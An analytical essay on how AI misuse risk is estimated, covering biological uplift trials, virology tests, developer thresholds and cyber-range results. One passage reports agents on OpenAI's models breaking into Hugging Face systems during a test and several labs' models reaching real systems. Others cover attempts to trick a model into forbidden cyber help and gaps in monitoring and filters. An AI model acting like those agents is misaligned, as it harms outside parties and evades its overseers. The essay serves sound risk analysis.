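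The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. One plausible reason is that a mediocre tool can slow down or mislead a skilled attacker. The other reason is a flaw in the method. The language model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed. A reader who took the results at face value might drop state espionage from a list of AI threats partly because of how the model expresses uncertainty.

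In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6 per cent on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the language model's estimates were equally low in the other scenarios, most of the published results are far too low.

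The human estimates also had problems. More than three-quarters of their simulated outcomes were below the average, which a few very large outcomes pulled up. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same estimate however capable the model was. Experts have reason to state a wider range when their estimate is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from other estimates ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

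Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and think they are more useful for comparisons. That is sensible, but the scenarios being compared need the same kind of estimator, because one estimated by people would rank above an equally dangerous one estimated by a language model. The scenario models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around every safeguard, which raises the estimates. The treatment of rare, very large losses probably lowers them, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

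The modelling produces predictions that others can check. For example, one ransomware model predicts that once AI can do all the tasks in one of the test sets, each criminal group will launch many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. It would be hard to attribute the rise to AI, since AI models and attacks are both changing quickly, but the absence of a rise would be evidence against the estimate.

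### Forecasts of biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4 per cent if there were also stronger safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA.

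Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, before the study came out. Taken literally, the specialists' figures imply that the world is already at the higher level of risk. They might not accept that, because an ability that arrives five years early may be less useful to an attacker than they had imagined. But the arrival date was the only part of the forecast that could be checked quickly, and most of the specialists had put it years too late.

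The risk figures are much harder to test. Ten years without such an event would barely help anyone choose between them, because the chance of that is 86 per cent under the higher figure and 97 per cent under the lower. The fivefold increase is good evidence of how seriously these specialists take the ability, but weaker evidence of the risk.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has studied how test results relate to forecasts like these. Murray and colleagues describe two of its 2025 studies, one by Luca Righetti on biological attacks and one by John Halstead and Righetti on computer worms. Each starts with a hypothetical test result. For example, if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to produce a pathogen of a certain complexity, how much more likely would an epidemic started by a lone attacker become?

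The answer depends on how often people try. If, for illustration, one such person tried each year and one success in fifty led to an epidemic, the extra ten points would add 0.1 successes a year and raise the annual risk by about 0.2 percentage points. With one attempt a decade, the risk would rise by only 0.02 points. Laboratory trials with novices can measure the extra ten points but not the number of attempts. GovAI's approach has the advantage of making its assumption about attempts explicit, so critics can challenge it, whereas a capability threshold alone leaves that assumption unstated.

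### Words, stories and predictions

Some analysts avoid numbers because they can give false precision. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks catastrophic terrorism down into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity, much as SaferAI does, but describes how likely each is to change with phrases such as "likely or probable". It finds, with low confidence, a "realistic possibility" that AI-enabled coordination will increase all three. This wording is candid about the uncertainty, but phrases can't be multiplied, so a reader can't tell whether the three possibilities together make a large risk or a small one. A wide numerical range expresses the same uncertainty and can still be used in a calculation.

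*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes combining written scenarios with numerical estimates. One group writes a detailed account of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of experienced estimators judges how likely it is within a set period and how large the losses would be. The estimators revise their figures as real events occur. A detailed account, unlike a vague question, ensures that they all judge the same event. But detail also risks producing what Schneier calls movie-plot threats, so the method depends heavily on estimators not rating a scenario as more likely because its story is compelling.

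*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, supposes that such an attack has happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments helped cause it. It outlines two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

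Stephen Casper, one of its authors, described the thinking to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* His group defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds it took from laws on frontier AI. Casper expects the harm to come from the biological, chemical and cyber risks that companies and governments already worry about. He expects the AI system involved to be either a poorly safeguarded model that its developer controls or one whose weights anybody can download.

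Writing such predictions down in advance is useful because people will claim after an attack that they foresaw it. Some predictions are easier to prove wrong than others, though. The prediction about the type of system would be wrong only if terrorists used a well-safeguarded closed model, and few people would call a model's safeguards good after a successful attack. Someone would have to define "poorly safeguarded" beforehand to make the prediction testable. Predictions about how an attack will happen also can't be proven wrong until one occurs, so they are less useful than a yearly probability for deciding what to study now.

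### What the estimates leave out

An attack with guns or ordinary explosives could pass the Belfer Center's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, but the nine predictions do not cover it. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give such conventional threats similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* offers some historical support, arguing that terrorists have tended to choose technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the AI threats people anticipate come from speculative worst cases. In SaferAI's formula, this supports a low number of attempts with exotic weapons and a higher number with familiar ones. It gives less reason to think terrorists will avoid AI itself, which is already cheap and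 easy to get.

These gaps are hard to fill because data are scarce. Analysts need to count failed attacks to calculate a success rate, but criminals rarely publish their failures. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. An uplift ratio is no use for an attack that has never happened, because the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues accept that completely new kinds of attack need a different approach from theirs.

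The factors also influence one another. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be very useful to criminals. If it does, 300 groups attack once each and 15 per cent succeed; if not, 100 groups attack once each and 5 per cent succeed. The expected number of successes is 25, but multiplying the average number of groups, 200, by the average success rate, 10 per cent, gives 20. SaferAI's models do not include this link between success and the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues suggest adding it.

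They also concede that their selection favours familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following twelve months. Eleven months later, Google reported the attack that AI had run from start to finish. One case doesn't prove them wrong about the size of the risk, but experts had suggested an AI agent acting as the attacker, and the selection filters made such novel scenarios less likely to be chosen. A team that ranks scenarios by estimated risk therefore has reason to keep a few places on its list for scenarios whose risk it cannot yet estimate.

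## Do test results show what a real attacker could do? The evidence on biological weapons

GovAI's epidemic calculations depend on how much AI raises a novice's chance of producing a pathogen. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2023, and their results seem to conflict. The best language models now outscore nearly all virologists on questions about laboratory work. But in an eight-week study in a real laboratory in 2025, novices with AI completed the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

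Some people infer danger from high test scores because a model that answers better than a specialist gives every user a specialist to consult. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on attackers lacking tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down. Its case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemistry to build a bomb.

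Others hold that the need for hands-on skill, materials and organisation still stops nearly everyone, and that better answers to questions do not change this. They consider the bomb-maker weak evidence because making explosives is different from making viruses, and because the public seldom hears about amateurs who gave up. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reported that quite a few scientists consider present protections sufficient.

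Both sides can cite competent studies, because the studies measure different things:

| Design | What researchers compare | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Nothing: people simply question a chatbot | The chatbot gives out relevant information | Whether a web search would have done as well |
| Knowledge test | A model's answers and experts' answers | What the model knows | Whether a user could draw the knowledge out and apply it |
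| Planning trial | Written plans made with and without AI | Whether AI improves plans | Whether anyone could carry them out |
| Computer-based trial | Novices' answers with and without AI | Whether novices can get the knowledge out of a model | Whether it helps them in a laboratory |
| Laboratory trial | Novices' physical work with and without AI | Whether AI helps inexperienced people do the work | Obtaining materials, organising the project, wanting to do harm |
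| Expert red-teaming | A model's help and what experts already know | Whether the model offers something these experts lack | Whether other experts would agree |

### The first studies

The earliest well-known study was a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, in which Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training question chatbots about pandemic pathogens for an hour. The chatbots supplied relevant information, and Soice and colleagues warned that such systems could widen access to dangerous biology. But no comparison group did the exercise with only a search engine, so the study lacked the baseline that Kapoor and colleagues ask for.

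Two studies in 2024 added the missing comparison between people with and without a language model. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams play attackers and write plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts judged how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance could explain any gap between the two groups. OpenAI ran a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Average accuracy scores were higher with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

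EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a summary of the debate, calls the RAND result the strongest evidence against immediate concern. The result was good evidence about 2023 models, but it quickly went out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a December 2024 literature review by a team from several universities and companies, which concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. OpenAI reversed its own assessment four months later.

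### What a virology score measures

Most of the rising scores come from knowledge tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These question sets are popular because they are the only kind of evaluation that lets outsiders compare scores across companies and years.

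The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions are about solving practical problems in the laboratory. When SecureBio's researchers published it in 2025, the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it, even on questions from their own specialities.

The virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent, in large part because of how the test is marked. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Suppose a question has five statements and the answerer judges each one independently. A virologist who is right about each statement 74 per cent of the time will get the whole question right about 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵). A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will score 59 per cent. Claude Mythos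 5.1, a recent Anthropic model, scored 58 per cent. The model is more accurate than the average virologist who took the test, but its score, which is more than twice as high, exaggerates the gap.

The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues for help, as they would at work. Published scores are not all comparable, either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that include images. It also notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a frightened or careless amateur would ask for the right piece of it, recognise it and use it correctly.

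### Opus 4 and the threshold it did not reach

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon and graders scored them. People with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Every plan contained critical failures.

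Opus 4 had therefore raised the average score by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk and that the risk would stay acceptable at 2.8 times or less, so the model was within the acceptable range. The company nevertheless gave it the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which include measures to stop the model from helping with weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

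This caution was reasonable, because Anthropic could not have known whether Opus 4's true uplift was above or below the limit of 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 scores would have given a ratio of 2.8. Chance could easily produce a difference of 2.5 points in a small group, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials of this type had only about eight to ten participants. Sonnet 4, with an uplift of about 1.7, was much further below the limit, and Anthropic kept it under the weaker protections.

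The trial is less persuasive as evidence of danger. Graders scored the quality of a document, so 2.53 times the score does not mean 2.53 times the chance of a successful attack. A plan with one critical failure may be as useless as a plan with five. But a real attacker could keep working for longer than the trial lasted, and could go back to the model to find the mistakes. How much that would help depends on whether the attacker could tell good advice from bad, which a planning trial does not test.

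### Novices at the computer

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, both using models from 2025. The first, by Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, took place entirely on computers. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, gave some of them several leading models, and restricted the others to the internet. Both groups worked on questions and problems from eight biological tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

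Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had also taken four of the tests, and novices with AI outscored them on three. Despite safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information with possible harmful uses.

This is strong evidence that novices can get knowledge out of the models, which knowledge tests alone could not show. The design has some weaknesses, though they seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with and without AI, while the other 47 mostly did one long task each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions posted online.

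The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. The novices made the answers worse by asking poor questions or overruling good replies. This supports the sceptics' view that a model's score overstates what a user will get from it. But it also means that uplift could be larger than measured if users were more skilled or if models required less skill from them.

### Novices in the laboratory

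The second study was the largest randomised trial so far of AI help with physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together served as a safe stand-in for producing a virus. Their only training was in safety, plus four hours on how to use language models. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had made them.

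The researchers had registered their main measure in advance: how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without it did (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

Too few participants succeeded for the trial to measure AI's effect precisely. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected more of the novices to succeed, about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group. A panel of specialists and superforecasters had also predicted too many successes, at 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the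 trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on a task where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, which was just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, they found that 21 of the steps had been completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered, but the evidence still fits a modest benefit better than no benefit.

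Participants' opinions of AI's usefulness may be the trial's best evidence for sceptics. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. By the eighth week, people with AI had somewhat less confidence in it, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

About one in 15 inexperienced people in the internet group completed the core tasks with no teacher and no AI, so a lack of hands-on experience was not an absolute barrier to those tasks. This does not mean that one novice in 15 could make a weapon, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the researchers had simplified some tasks and separated them from each other.

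### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

If AI did not raise completion much, what to expect from newer models depends on the reason. One possible explanation is that text cannot teach manual skill, which would also limit future models, at least those that communicate mainly by text. Another is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, a problem that would disappear as models improved.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in the participants' conversations and notebooks. (This is not the Rodriguez of Google DeepMind's cyberattack study.) For one of the tasks, the SecureBio team, working with RAND, examined a decision that participants could make at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that decision, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most appeared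 to have failed for lack of manual skill.

The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several options at once, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled the novices, and that they handle badly written questions better.

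If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, because the people who chose well were probably also more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one task, not the whole sequence. The reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial proved the importance of tacit knowledge, but it does not show that 2026 models would help novices more, because nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of those models with a new group of novices.

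In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), another group at SecureBio, challenge the idea of tacit knowledge more directly. They argue that the term covers both routine laboratory skills, which large numbers of students and amateurs acquire, and expert judgement, which takes years. Treating them as one makes the barrier look higher than it is. The distinction is useful, and anyone who appeals to tacit knowledge should specify which kind they mean. But the low completion rates are evidence against concluding that the routine skills are easy to learn. Specialists had expected at least twice as many novices to succeed, so people who already have these skills may underestimate how hard they are to learn alone.

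SecureBio helped create the virology test, supplied several authors of the computer-based study and wrote both of these articles. Much of the public case for concern therefore comes from a single organisation, although its scientists know the field well.

### Why both results can be right

A fourfold gain on computer-based tests and no clear gain in the laboratory can both be accurate. For example, six out of 100 novices might have the patience and dexterity to finish the physical work, and those six would also find the instructions on the internet. If all 100 had a good AI model, most of the other 94 would understand the task far better and their test scores would rise several times over. But they would still fail in the laboratory, so the number who finish would be six with or without AI.

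If AI had quadrupled completion in the laboratory trial as it quadrupled accuracy on computer-based tests, about 20 people in the AI group should have finished the core tasks, but four did. The trial was small and cannot exclude a doubling, but it is strong evidence that the gain on computer-based tests did not fully carry over to the laboratory with the models of mid-2025. Anyone who converts a test score directly into a risk of attack has to explain this result.

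The trial also does not show that AI is safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, specialised tools and more practised users could all do better. The average effect may not be the most important measure either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that an uplift of 1.42 times does not worry him much, and that he worries more about AI enabling people to do things they previously could not do at all. An average can hide such people. If AI took two people in a thousand from no chance of success to a good chance, a trial with 77 people in the AI group would probably include none of them.

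### Acting as though the threshold has passed

Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed its threshold for known weapons, without waiting for conclusive evidence. It said so in the risk report it published in August 2026, according to a news summary on Webull. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with the potential for catastrophe. Anthropic repeated its position in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, where it said that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model crossed the threshold, and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier, weaker models as though they did.

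This decision about safeguards does not establish that novices can now build weapons. Someone sceptical about uplift could still support it, because unnecessary safeguards would block some biologists' research, while a dangerous model with no protection in place could lead to an epidemic. Anthropic rates the remaining risk from known weapons as low but not negligible, after calling it "very low" in February.

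Anthropic says that once the protections for a capability are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has that capability. This is an efficient use of its staff, but treating the threshold as passed could leave the public with less evidence about known weapons just as models become strong enough for that evidence to matter.

The policy also makes safety depend on the filters working, so a company that assumes its models are dangerous has to assume that a gap in the filters is dangerous too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in the same report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on the models. thezvi puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000 and worries mainly that there may be other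 mistakes like this one.

### The judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic's second threshold is for weapons that do not yet exist. A model crosses it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Trials with novices are almost irrelevant to this threshold. The scientists in the five biology cases that Anthropic's investigators described, for example, already had the training that novices lack.

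The automated tests are no longer enough to establish what a real attacker could do either. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on the virology test. On a separate biological design problem, it matched the best of 57 people from the US job market for biologists who work with machine learning. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, based mainly on reports from people who had worked with it.

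Experts in biology and chemistry rated the model's help on a scale from 0, no better than a textbook, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The testers complained that the model rarely offered new ideas, went along with weak plans, and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. People carried these mistakes forward unless they knew how to challenge its advice. Hong and colleagues suspected that the novices in their study had the same problem.

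A different exercise suggested the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a partner skilled at using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

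That looks a lot like a model substituting for scarce expertise, which is what the threshold describes. Anthropic answers that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems the model had missed. An exercise with five teams is too small to show whether that edge was real. The specialists also weren't the world leaders the threshold mentions, and a defensive plan on paper is far from a working weapon. The result justifies running a bigger exercise, but it doesn't justify declaring the threshold crossed.

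Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, but they thought Anthropic had relied too much on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts to reach that conclusion. They estimated that the human participants in the biological design problem had received resources worth two to ten times as much as those given to the model, so the test may have understated what the model could do. They also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks before release, although it had brought in outsiders for other kinds of risk.

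The first of these criticisms is the most serious. If one chemist out of three finds a model useless and the other two find it as good as a specialist, the panel's verdict depends on who happened to be on it. Anthropic seems to recognise this uncertainty, because it has restricted access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it judges that neither model crosses the threshold.

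The company's risk estimate for novel weapons is just as uncertain. According to thezvi, the August report puts the chance that a group attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. thezvi objects that the chance of success must depend on how much AI helps. He is right, so a panel's opinion of whether a model deserves a 2 or a 4 could change the estimate a lot.

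### Results that would change minds

Sceptics should change their position on novices if a new laboratory trial, with current models and practised users, finds that the AI group completes clearly more of the work. The trial would have to be much bigger than the 2025 one, which had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone and AI doubles that, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

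People who infer danger from test scores should change their minds if a trial of that size, using models that score far higher than those of 2025, found no difference and was precise enough to rule out a doubling. That would be good evidence that the tests measure something that does not limit novices. For novel weapons, the most useful result would come from repeating the crop-disease exercise with dozens of teams, specialists who really are world-leading, and graders from outside the company.

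Both sides can explain away results that count against them. Sceptics can accept that AI helps in the laboratory but argue that materials and organisation, which Hong and colleagues deliberately left out of their trial, are still barriers. They may well be right, but they should commit to that position before the next result, not after it. Their opponents can dismiss any null result because it concerns old models. There is always some truth in that objection. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and two of the models in it had come out during its last three weeks. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would make the objection much harder to defend.

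## How far ahead of current capability should a threat model look? The evidence on cyberattacks

Laboratory trials go out of date as models improve. This problem is worse for threat models, because people use them to make decisions about AI systems that nobody has built yet. A threat model that covers only what current systems can do may be out of date within months, but one that looks years ahead may consist mostly of things that never happen.

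Developers and governments can therefore waste money and block legitimate users by acting early on a danger that never comes, or they can wait for proof and find that the danger arrives before the safeguards are ready. The 2026 edition of the international report by Bengio and colleagues, summarised in One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, calls this the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes much longer to gather.

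Suppose early safeguards cost *C*, being late would cost *L*, and the danger arrives with probability *p*. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, acting early is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. For example, $20 million safeguards would be worth building against a $2 billion loss if the danger had more than a 1 per cent chance of arriving. Writing down a threshold takes a few weeks of staff time, so even a remote danger can justify it. Withholding a finished model can cost far more, so the danger has to be much more likely. A developer can therefore reasonably look years ahead when it writes thresholds but only months ahead when it restricts a product.

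### Does evidence have to come first?

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in Science, Bommasani, who helped design the six-step framework for marginal risk, and many colleagues argue that AI policy should rely on credible evidence and speed up its production. They propose that governments monitor harm from released models, protect outside researchers who look for problems, encourage developers to test models before release and require them to disclose more about their safety practices.

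The best argument for this position is that without a standard of evidence, policymakers tend to write rules in response to the most frightening scenario. For example, if a government had restricted chatbots because of MIT's 2023 classroom exercise on pandemics, RAND's later null result would have suggested that the restriction had real drawbacks and little or no benefit. Rules are also often hard to repeal.

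Casper, who later co-wrote the Belfer Center's pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism, made the opposing case with Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but object to demanding a great deal of it before any regulation. They argue that researchers have more evidence about harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, so a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect other harms. They also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence about risks.

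Both groups want more testing and disclosure, but it is harder to decide what a developer should do while the evidence is missing. The historical argument doesn't settle this, because a demand for evidence can be reasonable even if tobacco companies once abused similar demands. The argument about measurement is stronger, because finding out whether a model can break into a well-protected network requires someone to build one and test the model on it. Until that happens, a developer can infer very little about the danger from the lack of evidence.

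### If-then commitments

Frontier safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can break into well-protected networks without help, the developer will not release it until safeguards can stop criminals from using it that way.

This is a good compromise because people can accept it without agreeing about the future. A sceptic who thinks the ability is 20 years away gives up almost nothing, because the expensive precautions start only when there is evidence that they are needed. Someone who expects the ability next year gets a promise from the developer before it has a product to protect.

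A developer still has to recognise when the condition has come true. OpenAI has dealt with this by acting before it was sure. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It then put all uses of Astra as an agent under monitoring, including in training and testing. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out requires much less proof than waiting until it has been shown, so uncertainty counts in favour of caution.

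The precaution also has to work. By 1 September, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a more basic objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They argue that developers list the dangers they can foresee and then treat the list as nearly complete. The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but it presents the writers' own views, not MIRI's. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, the newest from March 2025, and compared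 them with practice in the petroleum industry, where investigators use accidents and near misses to identify and document previously unknown risks. They want AI developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits.

Events in the summer of 2026 support part of their argument. During a cyber test, agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No criminal was involved, so a threat model for misuse would not have included the incident. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered most risky, but later acknowledged that the monitoring did not cover every training run or other use in which models had tools. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached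 real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

Their remedy is harder to accept. A developer can estimate the risk from dangers nobody has imagined, but no one could check the estimate, and a company that wanted to continue could choose a low one. Broad precautions seem more useful. Isolating test systems from the internet and monitoring everything a model does with tools can stop harms nobody anticipated. If-then commitments are worth having for the dangers developers can name, as long as they don't replace these precautions.

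### The record from 2025 to 2026

Cyberattacks are an unusually good test of forward-looking threat models because OpenAI defined its thresholds before any model met them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these definitions. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

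OpenAI published these definitions in April 2025. Before that month, no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Anyone judging only by demonstrated abilities would have had to call both thresholds speculative.

The High threshold stayed hypothetical for about ten months, until OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. The Critical threshold stayed hypothetical for about 16 months, until August and September 2026. The periods are about 26 and 32 months if counted from December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of its framework. That count is rougher because OpenAI revised the framework in between.

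AISI's tests provide evidence from outside the companies. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In one of them, The Last Ones, a full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32. The network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of the same model doubled the number of successes.

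AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier network, it had no deliberate weak route for models to find. It took five months to build, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run.

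| Network | Model | Complete successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10, with an average of 16 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10, with an average of 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

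Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck. If the model's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, the chance of 12 in a row would be less than one in 20.

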